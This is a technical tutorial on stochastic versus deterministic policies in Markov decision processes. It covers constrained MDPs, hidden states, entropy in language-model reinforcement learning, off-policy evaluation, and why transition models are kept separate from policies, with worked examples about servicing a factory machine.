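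If the set of actions is finite, some action has the highest value. If the available actions were all the numbers below 1, and each gave a reward equal to itself, every policy could be improved and none would be optimal. According to an abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell proved in 1970 that if any optimal policy exists, a stationary one does. Infinite state sets cause another difficulty, which *Infinite horizon MDPs* illustrates with a process that moves from s to s/γ and never gives a reward. The true value is the bounded solution, 0 everywhere, but V(s) = s also solves the equation because multiplying by γ cancels the growth.

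### A limit on services

Suppose the factory shares its engineers with others, and a machine that starts out good may use at most 0.625 discounted services.

Let x be the discounted services, g the discounted visits to good, and y the discounted runs of a worn machine. Counting arrivals in good gives g = 1 + 0.6g + 0.8x, so g = 2.5 + 2x. All visits add up to 5, which leaves y = 2.5 − 3x. The value of any policy is therefore

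10g + 2y − 2x = 30 + 12x.

| Policy, starting from good | Discounted services | Value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 30 | yes |
| Service when worn | 0.833 | 40 | no |
| Coin flip | 0.625 | 37.5 | yes |

No policy within the limit can be worth more than 30 + 12 × 0.625 = 37.5, so "coin flip" is optimal. The only deterministic stationary policy that meets the limit is worth 30. The key step of the proof is still true, but it no longer shows that a deterministic policy is optimal, because the limit applies to the policy as a whole and the operator can't choose the best action in each state separately.

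*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) describes the discounted visits that policies can produce as a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the visits of deterministic stationary policies. The value is a linear function of the visits, so without a limit it reaches its maximum at a corner. A limit can cut off the best corner, and the optimum then lies on the cut. Here the solid is just a line from x = 0 to x = 5/6, and the limit cuts it at 0.625.

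An optimal policy needs little randomization. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the agent has to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. They also proved that the agent can stop randomizing after some step. In the machine example, the operator can refuse all services before step 3, service a worn machine with probability 0.51 at step 3, and always service it after that. This policy too uses 0.625 discounted services and is worth 37.5, and it randomizes at most once. Denardo and colleagues give a third form, in which the agent randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start. Picking "service when worn" with probability 3/4 and "keep running" otherwise also uses 0.625 discounted services.

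A deterministic operator with memory can also use the limit exactly, by tracking how much of the allowance remains. From a worn machine, policies that run it first can use anything from 0 to 4/3 discounted services, and policies that service it first can use from 1 to 5/3. These ranges overlap, so for any allowance up to 5/3 the operator can pick a suitable action and carry the remaining allowance forward. With γ = 0.5 the ranges would be 0 to 0.56 and 1 to 1.11, so an operator with a worn machine and an allowance of 0.8 could use all of it only by choosing at random.

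Changing the reward cannot replace the limit. If the factory charged an extra 12 for each service, the value would be 30 + 12x − 12x = 30 for every policy. With a lower charge, the operator would always service a worn machine, and with a higher one, never. No charge therefore singles out the policy that uses 0.625. This is one reason to state such requirements separately from the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) does. In its grid experiments, an agent had to keep its expected path length and its probability of hitting a rock below set levels while spreading its visits evenly. The algorithm returns a set of policies with a probability for each, and the agent draws one at the start of an episode.

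Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers such problems at length, though Derman and Strauch already had them in mind in 1966. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies Altman's theorems to trials that choose each patient's treatment based on earlier outcomes. In these trials, too, the number of random actions in a state need not exceed the number of constraints.

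Chance helps here because the limit applies to an average. If the rule were "never more than two services", every action the policy might choose would have to obey it, because any action with a positive probability is sometimes taken. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves a result of this kind for constraints that must hold at every step, showing that mixing a safe action with an unsafe one only moves the violation to the next step.

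Limits on averages also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality. An operator who applied the 0.625 limit afresh to a newly worn machine would service it with probability 1/6, but the best plan starting from a good machine uses probability 1/2. That plan still meets the limit on average because some machines wear out late and use less than their share of it. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the only optimal policy may violate the principle when the limits apply to expected frequencies, and that limits on each individual trajectory avoid the problem.

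Changing the criterion, like adding a limit, can make it necessary to choose by chance. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) replaces the average reward with conditional value at risk, which averages over one tail of the reward distribution. The agent may need to randomize in one state to maximize this value, because a wider spread of rewards suits a risk-seeking agent, but it never needs to randomize to minimize it.

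### A state the agent cannot see

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), give a small example of the second exception. Its two states can be pictured as a left room and a right room that look the same. Going right from the left room, or left from the right room, takes the agent across and gives a reward of 1. Going the other way leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −1. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would cross at every step and, with γ = 0.8, get a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

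An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities in both rooms. If it always goes right, it earns 1 from the left room and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. If it flips a fair coin, its expected reward is 0 at each step. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate.

| Policy | Return from the left room | Return from the right room |
|---|---|---|
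| Always right | −3 | −5 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, beginning with right | 5 | 3 |

Larger rewards would widen the gaps without limit. The coin helps because the best action differs between two situations that the agent can't tell apart, so any fixed choice is wrong in one of them indefinitely. The coin doesn't have to be fair. From the left room, going right with probability 9/16 has a value of 0.0625, compared with 0 for a fair coin. If both rooms are equally likely at the start, the fair coin is the best memoryless policy.

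The covered machine shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Suppose its operator sees neither its state nor its rewards, and can order a service at any time for 2, even when the machine is good. Starting from the good state, never servicing is worth 30, and ordering a service with probability 1/20 at every step is worth 30.2. With memory, the operator could count the runs and order a service after every fourth one, which is worth 33.5, so choosing at random recovers only a little of what memory could add.

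An agent that remembers its whole history doesn't need to choose by chance, because it can treat that history as the state and choose a best action for each one. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. It also cites an algorithm by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh that looks for stochastic memoryless policies. Williams and Singh studied these policies in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* because reconstructing the hidden state is known to take a lot of computation.

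An opponent who learns to predict the agent gives another reason to randomize, but then the environment no longer has a fixed T.

### Chance as an aid to learning

In the examples with a limit or a hidden state, the best policy was random. Agents that learn also randomize even when the best policy is deterministic, because trying actions at random helps them find it.

An operator who never services a worn machine will never learn what a service does. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values from experience, is sure to find the best policy in a finite MDP only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as Singh and colleagues point out. This exploration need not reduce reward much. An operator who services a worn machine 95 per cent of the time and runs it otherwise gets 39.8 when the machine starts in good condition, compared with a maximum of 40.

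Policies that become deterministic too early can stop improving. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* presents a method that improves the policies of a team one member at a time. If each member switched fully to its best response, all the policies would be deterministic after one round. Some situations would then have almost no chance of occurring, and a better choice of action there would no longer raise the team's return. The method therefore moves each policy only part of the way toward the best response.

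Random policies also allow gradual improvement. A deterministic policy can only switch from one action to another, but the probability p of servicing a worn machine can change by a small amount. The earlier formula V(worn) = (10 + 80p) / (1 + 2p) has slope 60 / (1 + 2p)², which is always positive, so increasing p in small steps keeps raising the value until p = 1. Puterman and Chan note that some learning algorithms, and the formulation of MDPs as linear programs, rely on being able to vary the policy continuously.

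Learning programs usually adjust p through a score θ, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) times the slope above. It is 3.75 at p = 1/2, but only 0.57 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.001. A policy that has almost settled on the wrong action therefore learns very slowly.

Entropy measures how far a policy is from settling. For a choice with probabilities p_i it is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i.

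Entropy measures how random a choice is. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.20 for a 95-to-5 choice and 0 for a certain choice. To keep a policy from settling on one action too early, designers can add an entropy bonus, α times the entropy, to the objective. The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. If the operator receives it at every step when the machine is worn, the optimal probability of servicing the machine falls from 1 to 0.98 for α = 1 and to about 0.68 for α = 4. A designer who wants the original optimum has to keep α small or reduce it over time.

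### Entropy in language models

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which makes the language model a stochastic policy. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 0, the language model always takes the most likely token, so the policy is deterministic.

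Training with verifiable rewards tends to reduce this entropy. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one search agent's logged entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, while the agent stopped exploring. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy usually drops early and then declines towards zero, and attributes this to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it.

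Whether an update sharpens or flattens the distribution depends on how likely the token already is. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one sharpens it. For example, if the probability of one of two tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.28 nats. Rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one flattens the distribution. Since a language model mostly draws likely tokens, most rewards go to likely tokens. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens from answers with above-average rewards are the main cause of the collapse in entropy.

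A fall in entropy is not always a fault. If the aim is one correct answer to each problem, a deterministic policy can be optimal, and training should move towards it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls. Under this formula, performance cannot exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward, without known solutions, and reported better reasoning.

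Jin and colleagues tested whether gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, once as usual and once with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. In the usual run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose quickly and then levelled off. With the bonus, entropy dipped and recovered, and accuracy ended higher than in the usual run. The formula therefore describes only runs in which nothing counteracts the fall in entropy.

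Other work supports this. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that the stronger of two entropy bonuses prevented collapse more effectively and gave better test results. *STARE* (2026) reweights the tokens that affect entropy most. Across language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it kept training stable for thousands of steps and beat other methods by 4 to 8 per cent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) steers entropy along a chosen curve and reports continued improvement where other methods level off.

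However, average entropy is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, 0.09 on MATH-500 and −0.89 on a programming test. This may be partly because the average doesn't show where the uncertainty occurs. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and at points where a language model checks or corrects itself. Losing alternatives there could matter more than losing them during a routine calculation.

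The loss also matters more when users draw several answers. Suppose a language model has two candidate answers to a problem, exactly one of which is right, and the first is right with probability 0.6. At temperature 0 it gives the first answer every time, so the chance of success stays at 0.6 after a second attempt. If it instead draws the first answer with probability 0.6 each time, at least one of two attempts is right with probability 0.76. Chance helps here, as in the two rooms, because independent attempts have no memory of each other. An agent that remembered its first attempt would try the other answer and always succeed.

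Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of success, using 64 answers per problem. When they made more updates on each batch of answers, average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by less than one percentage point, while the share of problems with at least one right answer fell. Training also made both right and wrong answers more probable and narrowed the gap between their probabilities, so the language model's confidence became less reliable as a sign of whether it was right.

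Entropy can also rise too far. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward suddenly collapsed, and found a sharp rise in entropy each time. They then estimated how each token's update would affect entropy and used the estimates to filter the updates. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept training stable in all four combinations of language model and dataset. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed sooner. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, it collapsed after about 250 steps, compared with about 500 without any filter. The stabilizing effect therefore depended on which updates they removed.

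YSS and colleagues chose settings in which training collapses, so their results don't show how common collapse is. Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest why training can fail with entropy either falling or rising. With GRPO's usual clipping limit of 20 per cent, entropy fell, and it fell faster with more updates per batch. When they let the probability of rewarded tokens rise by up to 28 per cent, entropy rose, and more updates sped up the rise. YSS and colleagues made four updates per batch and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the same limit.

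## Why the policy is left out of the model

Each comparison of policies so far has kept the machine's transitions and rewards fixed and changed only the operator's rule. That practice rests on an argument with four premises:

1. To ask which policy is best, one needs a set of policies to choose from.
2. To compare those policies, one needs something that stays the same whichever of them the agent follows.
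3. T and R stay the same, because they give the result of every available action in every state, including actions that a particular policy never takes.
4. A description with one policy built in gives only the results of the actions that this policy takes.

A description used to choose a policy must therefore cover all the available actions without committing the agent to any of them.

A policy can be any rule that picks an action from A(s) in each state s, so S and A determine the set of policies. Puterman and Chan therefore place policies among the "derived objects" of an MDP, which are constructed from its components. A fair comparison of policies usually requires holding the model fixed. If a factory bought a new machine on the day it switched from "keep running" to "service when worn", nobody could attribute a rise in earnings to the new policy. T and R can stay fixed across policies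 only if the environment responds to the action and not to the policy that chose it, and some environments also respond to the policy.

### Two machines with the same chain

To see what a built-in policy leaves out, suppose another factory has a machine that can't be repaired. Servicing it still costs 2 but leaves it worn. All its other transitions and rewards are the same as the original machine's.

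| Policy and starting state | Value on the original machine | Value on the irreparable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running, from good | 30 | 30 |
| Keep running, from worn | 10 | 10 |
| Service when worn, from good | 40 | 20 |
| Service when worn, from worn | 30 | −10 |

Under the policy "keep running", nobody services either machine, so both have the same Markov chain and the same rewards. No one could tell them apart even from an endless log, and recording the actions wouldn't help because the only action is "run". Yet the operator should service the original and leave the irreparable one alone.

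In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of prediction: what the agent observes given any actions, what it does given any observations, and what agent and environment produce together when connected. With a fixed policy and a visible state, the combined process is a Markov chain. To recover the environment's response from it, they divide the joint probability of an action and its result by the probability of the action. Under "coin flip", a worn machine is serviced and becomes good with probability 1/2, and the probability of service is also 1/2. The quotient is 1, which is the correct T(good|worn,service). Under "keep running", the machine is never serviced, so the quotient is 0/0, which Baltieri and colleagues mark with a special symbol for an undefined prediction.

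The argument for keeping the policy out of the model applies to choosing a policy, not to forecasting under one that is already settled. An insurer forecasting breakdowns at a factory that will never change its routine can work from the combined process of policy and environment, which may be far simpler than the full environment. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, an agent can either hold a hidden bit or set it by a fresh coin toss, and gets a noisy reading each time. Predicting the readings under any sequence of actions requires tracking infinitely many possible beliefs about the bit, because an agent that holds it for a long time keeps gathering evidence. Their controller holds the bit at most twice before tossing again, so five states are enough to predict everything that happens.

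### Improving a policy

Because T covers untried actions, an operator can work out whether to change a policy before changing it. Under the policy "keep running", servicing a worn machine has an action value of −2 + 0.8 × 30 = 22, compared with 10 for running it, so the operator should switch to servicing. For the irreparable machine, the action value of servicing is only −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6, so the operator should keep running it.

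The figure of 22 is for a single service. *Dynamic Programming* proves a theorem that extends the comparison to a permanent change. Let π′ be a deterministic policy with

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s.

Following π′ for one step and π from then on is therefore never worse than following π throughout. By the policy improvement theorem, following π′ permanently is then never worse either: V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state.

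The proof replaces the old decisions one at a time. Taking the first action from π′ brings an immediate reward and leads to a state whose value under π is V^π(s′). By assumption, taking the next action from π′ as well cannot lower that value, so we can replace the second decision, then the third, and so on. Discounting makes the remaining decisions matter less and less, and in the limit the agent follows π′ throughout. For the machine, we can watch this happen by letting the operator service it the first k times it is worn and keep running it afterwards:

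| Number of services, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from worn | 10 | 22 | 26.8 | 28.72 | 30 |

The first service adds 12, and each further one adds 0.4 times as much as the one before. The gains add up to 12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20, which is the whole difference between the two policies.

Howard's policy iteration repeats this step until no change helps. For the machine, it stops after the switch to "service when worn". A policy that no single change can improve satisfies the optimality equation, so it is optimal. The method must end because each round before the last strictly improves the policy, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies.

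Policy iteration often ends quickly. *Dynamic Programming* gives the example of a manager who runs two car rental locations with room for 20 cars each. Each rental earns $10, and moving a car overnight costs $2, with at most five moves a night. The state is the number of cars at each location, so there are 441 states. Starting from the policy of never moving a car, policy iteration reached the optimal policy after four improvements.

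The method can also start from a policy of unknown origin, such as one that a neural network learned. In *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use each policy's trajectory as training data for the next policy. For deterministic problems with a fixed starting state, they guarantee that the cost from that state never rises from one policy to the next, provided a consistency condition holds. Their guarantee doesn't extend to other states, whereas the classical theorem covers every state.

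### Judging one policy from another's data

The calculations above need T, but an operator who doesn't know T can still use the separation to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has followed. Suppose a factory has logs from "coin flip" and wants to know what "service when worn" would have earned. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) call the policy that produced the data the behaviour policy, b, and the policy being assessed the target policy, π.

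Take the trajectory good, run, worn, service, good. Its probability is 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125 under "coin flip" and 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 under "service when worn". The ratio is 2. The operator does not need to know the 0.25 to calculate it, because both probabilities contain the same chance of wear and it cancels. In general, the start and transition probabilities all cancel, leaving a product over the decisions:

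w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t).

Importance sampling multiplies each return by this weight before averaging. To see why this works, write G for the return and sum over trajectories:

Σ Pr_b(trajectory) × [Pr_π(trajectory) / Pr_b(trajectory)] × G = Σ Pr_π(trajectory) × G.

The left side is the average weighted return in the old data, and the right side is the expected return of the target policy. For two steps starting from a worn machine, the numbers are:

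| Actions | Probability under coin flip | Return | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service, run | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| run, run | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| run, service | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average return is 4, which is correct for "coin flip". The weighted average is 6, which is correct for "service when worn".

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. With a single trajectory, it is either 12 or 0. The problem gets worse with each decision. Suppose each trajectory runs until the operator has faced a worn machine ten times. On average, the operator services the machine all ten times in one trajectory out of 1,024. That trajectory has a weight of 1,024, and all the others have a weight of 0. The average weight is still 1, but a factory with a few hundred trajectories would most likely have none with a weight above 0.

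The difference between the target and behaviour policies matters as much as the number of decisions. Precup and colleagues tested their methods on 100 random MDPs with two actions in each state, where the target policy took the first action with probability 0.8. In one set of data the behaviour policy took both actions equally often, and in another it took the first with probability 0.2. After ten decisions, the average squared weight is about 22 with the first behaviour policy and about 131,000 with the second.

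They describe several ways to reduce the variance. One divides the sum of weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. A single trajectory with weight 2 and return 6 then gives 6 rather than 12. This estimate is biased, but it approaches the true value as data accumulate. Another weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later decisions cannot affect it. A third method needs no knowledge of the behaviour policy. At each step it combines the return from the action the agent took with current estimates for the other actions. In their experiments, the new methods improved on both whole-trajectory weighting and learning from one step at a time.

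None of these methods can replace data that do not exist. Precup and colleagues require the behaviour policy to give every action a positive probability in every state. Logs from "keep running" violate this because they contain no service. If the factory applied step-by-step weights to them, every reward after the machine first wore out would have weight 0. The estimate for "service when worn", starting from good, would settle at 25 instead of 40, because a worn machine would be treated as worth 0, and the error would not be visible in the data.

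### Gradients without a derivative of T

The same cancellation lets an agent improve a policy in small steps without knowing T. Suppose a parameter θ controls the policy. The logarithm turns the trajectory's probability into a sum:

log Pr(trajectory) = log μ(s_0) + Σ_t log T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

Only the last sum depends on θ, so the start distribution and T disappear when we take the derivative. Since the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the slope of the expected return is

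dV/dθ = E[ G × Σ_t d log π_θ(a_t|s_t)/dθ ].

This is a policy gradient. Let θ be the probability p of servicing a worn machine. Each service contributes 1/p to the sum, and each run of a worn machine contributes −1/(1 − p). At p = 1/2, these are 2 and −2. Over two steps from a worn machine:

| Actions | Probability | Return | Sum of derivatives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service, run | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
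| run, run | 0.25 | 3.6 | −4 | −3.6 |
| run, service | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The slope is 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. Differentiating the two-step value, 6p + 3.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p(1 − p), gives the same number but requires knowing what a service does. The operator who uses policy gradients only needs to record actions and returns and average the products.

T still matters because it determines which trajectories occur and how often. The method also needs coverage. If p were exactly 0, the operator would never see a service and could not estimate the slope. The formula assumes that the data come from the current policy, so an operator who has since changed p has to collect new trajectories or reweight the old ones. REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this kind, and later ones such as GRPO build on this formula.

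### New rewards and learned transitions

Separation also lets people reuse what they know about an environment for a different purpose. Suppose a new customer accepts lower quality, so that a run of the worn machine now earns 9 instead of 2. The transitions have not changed, and the operator can calculate the new values without any new observations:

| Policy under the new rewards | Value from good | Value from worn |
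|---|---|---|
| Service when worn | 40 | 30 |
| Keep running | 47.5 | 45 |

"Keep running" is now better, as it is whenever a run of the worn machine earns more than 6. An operator who had kept only the old policy and discarded T would not know this threshold.

The operator can also use the same learned T to evaluate any policy. A "coin flip" log with ten decisions about a worn machine contains about five services on average, and each is evidence about T(good|worn,service). The operator can pool this evidence and put the estimated probabilities into the Bellman equation, whereas importance sampling would discard almost every trajectory that long. Pooling relies on the Markov property. If the state left out something important, such as the hours since the last service, the pooled estimate would mix different situations. The importance weight would still be correct, because the environment's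 probabilities cancel even when they depend on the whole history.

Some research software has this kind of reuse built in. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adapter that inserts two functions into an existing simulator. One is a new reward function, computed from the previous state, the action and the next state, and the other determines what the agent observes. A program can then try many combinations of the two functions on the same simulated world and train an agent with each.

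### The separation in software

Gymnasium, an open-source library that grew out of OpenAI's Gym, gives researchers a standard way to connect agents to environments. An environment has two main functions. The reset function draws an initial state and returns an observation, and the step function takes one action, draws the next state from T, and returns a new observation and a reward. Neither function takes a policy. For the worn machine, step receives "run" or "service" and works the same way whether the choice came from a rule, a coin flip or a neural network.

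The library also has a version with separate functions for the initial state, the transition, the reward and the observation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, match each function to a component of a POMDP, except for one they added for practical reasons, which determines whether a state ends the episode. The agent doesn't need to see T as a table in either version. It can learn what an action does only by submitting it, as the operator of a real machine would.

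Towers and colleagues also distinguish episodes that end because of an event in the environment from those cut off by the experimenter's time limit. When the environment ends the episode, there are no further rewards, so the final state has value 0. After a time limit, the learning program should use its estimate of the final state's value, since the process could have continued. For example, if the time limit arrives just after the machine has worn out, the machine is worth 30 under "service when worn". If the program used 0 instead, its estimate of the machine's value would depend on the length of the experiment.

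Environments for language models now follow the same pattern. In the sample code for *GEM* (2025), a library for language-model agents, one line picks a random action, and a comment shows where a language model's choice would go instead. The rest of the loop stays the same. *Gym-Anything* (2026) turns ordinary computer programs into environments where the agent sees screenshots and acts by keyboard and mouse. Its developers ran more than 400 environments at once.

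Shared collections of environments make this practical for many groups. In October 2025, Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, launched a hub for common environments (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*). The project, OpenEnv, is still experimental and uses functions modelled on Gymnasium's. A committee that includes Nvidia and several smaller companies has coordinated it since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026).

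*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) studies agents that work in many environments. Each environment supplies a description of the task and the permitted actions, and the agent decides how to solve the task. The paper holds the environments fixed when comparing agents and treats any change to the specification as a new version. Gymnasium similarly requires a new version number when an environment's behaviour changes. Without such rules, a higher score could come from an easier task.

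### One language model, two policies

Engineers training a language model can end up with two policies when they meant to have one. For speed, they use one program to generate the answers and another to calculate the updates. Both programs load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The program that generates the answers is therefore the behaviour policy, and the one that calculates the updates is the target policy.

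The average difference is tiny. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measures it as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and finds 0.0008 per token for a standard sampling program. But the differences add up over an answer, to an average of 0.8 after 1,000 tokens. Individual tokens can also differ much more. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of up to 1.0 in probability, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0.

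*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two remedies. Engineers can make the two programs' arithmetic more similar or use importance weights. The weights are easy to calculate because the environment only adds the chosen token to the text, and does so the same way for both programs. If the updating program gives a token probability p and the sampling program gives it q, the weight is k = p/q.

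Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a few tokens dominate these weights. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If the updating program's odds are d times the sampling program's odds, then

k = p + (1 − p)d.

If d = 3, a token with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, while one with p = 0.99 gets 1.02. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of d hardly depends on how confident the language model is, so the same numerical disagreement has much more effect on unlikely tokens.

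Using the exact weights removes the bias in the choice of each token but adds variance. In a mixture-of-experts language model, each token activates only some parts of the network, and small numerical differences can change which parts. This makes large disagreements more common. On a trained model of this type, Yu and colleagues' upper bound on the sampling error was more than twenty times as large with the exact weights as without any correction.

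Many training systems therefore limit the weights. A fixed limit of 2 would reduce the 2.8 in the example and leave the 1.02 unchanged, although the disagreement behind them is the same. Yu and colleagues instead limit d, so the limit on k is lower for confident tokens. Limiting d to 2 would reduce the weights to 1.9 and 1.01. This limit brings back some bias but lowers variance. On three mixture-of-experts language models, their method had the best average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks among the methods they compared.

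Even the exact k corrects only for the choice of the next token given the text so far, not for how likely that text was. A full correction would need the product of the ratios over all earlier tokens, as in Precup and colleagues' formula, and that product would vary even more.

### Claims about untried actions

One could object that a complete T includes probabilities nobody has evidence for. If a factory has always run its machine and never serviced it, no observation supports T(good|worn,service) = 1. The log is equally consistent with a machine that service cannot repair, so on this view an honest description would leave the service entries blank.

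This is correct about the evidence, but the two possible entries imply different results for an experiment the operator could run tomorrow, and the operator's decision depends on which entry is true. Leaving the entry blank does not avoid the decision, because running the worn machine again is also a choice. It is the right choice only if a service would not help enough.

The operator can include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the machine is worn and a service either always works, with probability u, or never does. One service settles the question. If it works, the operator continues with "service when worn", for a total of −2 + 0.8 × 40 = 30. If it fails, the operator goes back to "keep running", for a total of −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6. Running the machine without ever trying a service is worth 10. The trial is therefore worthwhile if

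30u + 6(1 − u) > 10,

which means that u must be above 1/6. The operator can reach this conclusion without any record of a past service, but not without considering what a service might do.

The objection is stronger where a trial would be dangerous or irreversible. The missing entries must then come from similar machines or from engineering knowledge, and mistakes in them can cause large losses. An operator who used the original machine's service entries for one that can't be repaired would expect a value of 30 from the worn state and get −10.

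### Policies that encode the transitions

Another objection is that a capable agent's policy may already contain T, which would make the separation artificial. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports part of this objection. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of T.

Their agent receives a goal along with the history, and chooses an action for that goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem makes these assumptions:

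- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities do not change, and the agent can see the state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's policy is deterministic.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any policy has.

Someone who can question the policy about different goals can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

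√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.25, n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error bound is 0.06. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), it is 0.09. Even a poor agent therefore reveals T accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof estimates a transition probability from the bets an agent chooses. Suppose the operator may also service a good machine, so that every state has two actions. We ask the operator to run a good machine 100 times, servicing it whenever necessary, and to aim for either at most r runs ending in wear or more than r. The operator's first action shows which one it chose. More than r is the better bet when r is small, but at most r becomes better as r grows. If the true probability of wear is 0.25, a perfect operator switches at r = 25, which gives the estimate 25/100. An imperfect operator may switch a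 little early or late, which adds to the error. The irreparable machine does not meet the proof's assumptions, because it can never be good again after its first breakdown.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random behaviour, giving some more experience than others. The method recovered T more accurately from agents that could pursue longer goals, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The agents completely failed at some goals, which breaks the assumption about success rates, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The environments were small, so the experiment does not show whether the method would be practical for a large system.

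*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Acting at random makes the estimates less accurate for a given n, but the error still approaches zero as n grows.

The range of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not reveal anything about the size of the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

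The optimal policy for a single reward gives a little more information about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who initially regards all possible transition functions as equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that depends on the state. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits, because there are mⁿ policies and, by symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. The observer gains 2 bits with two states and two actions, and about 332 bits with 100 states and 10 actions, where the environment has 99,000 unknown probabilities.

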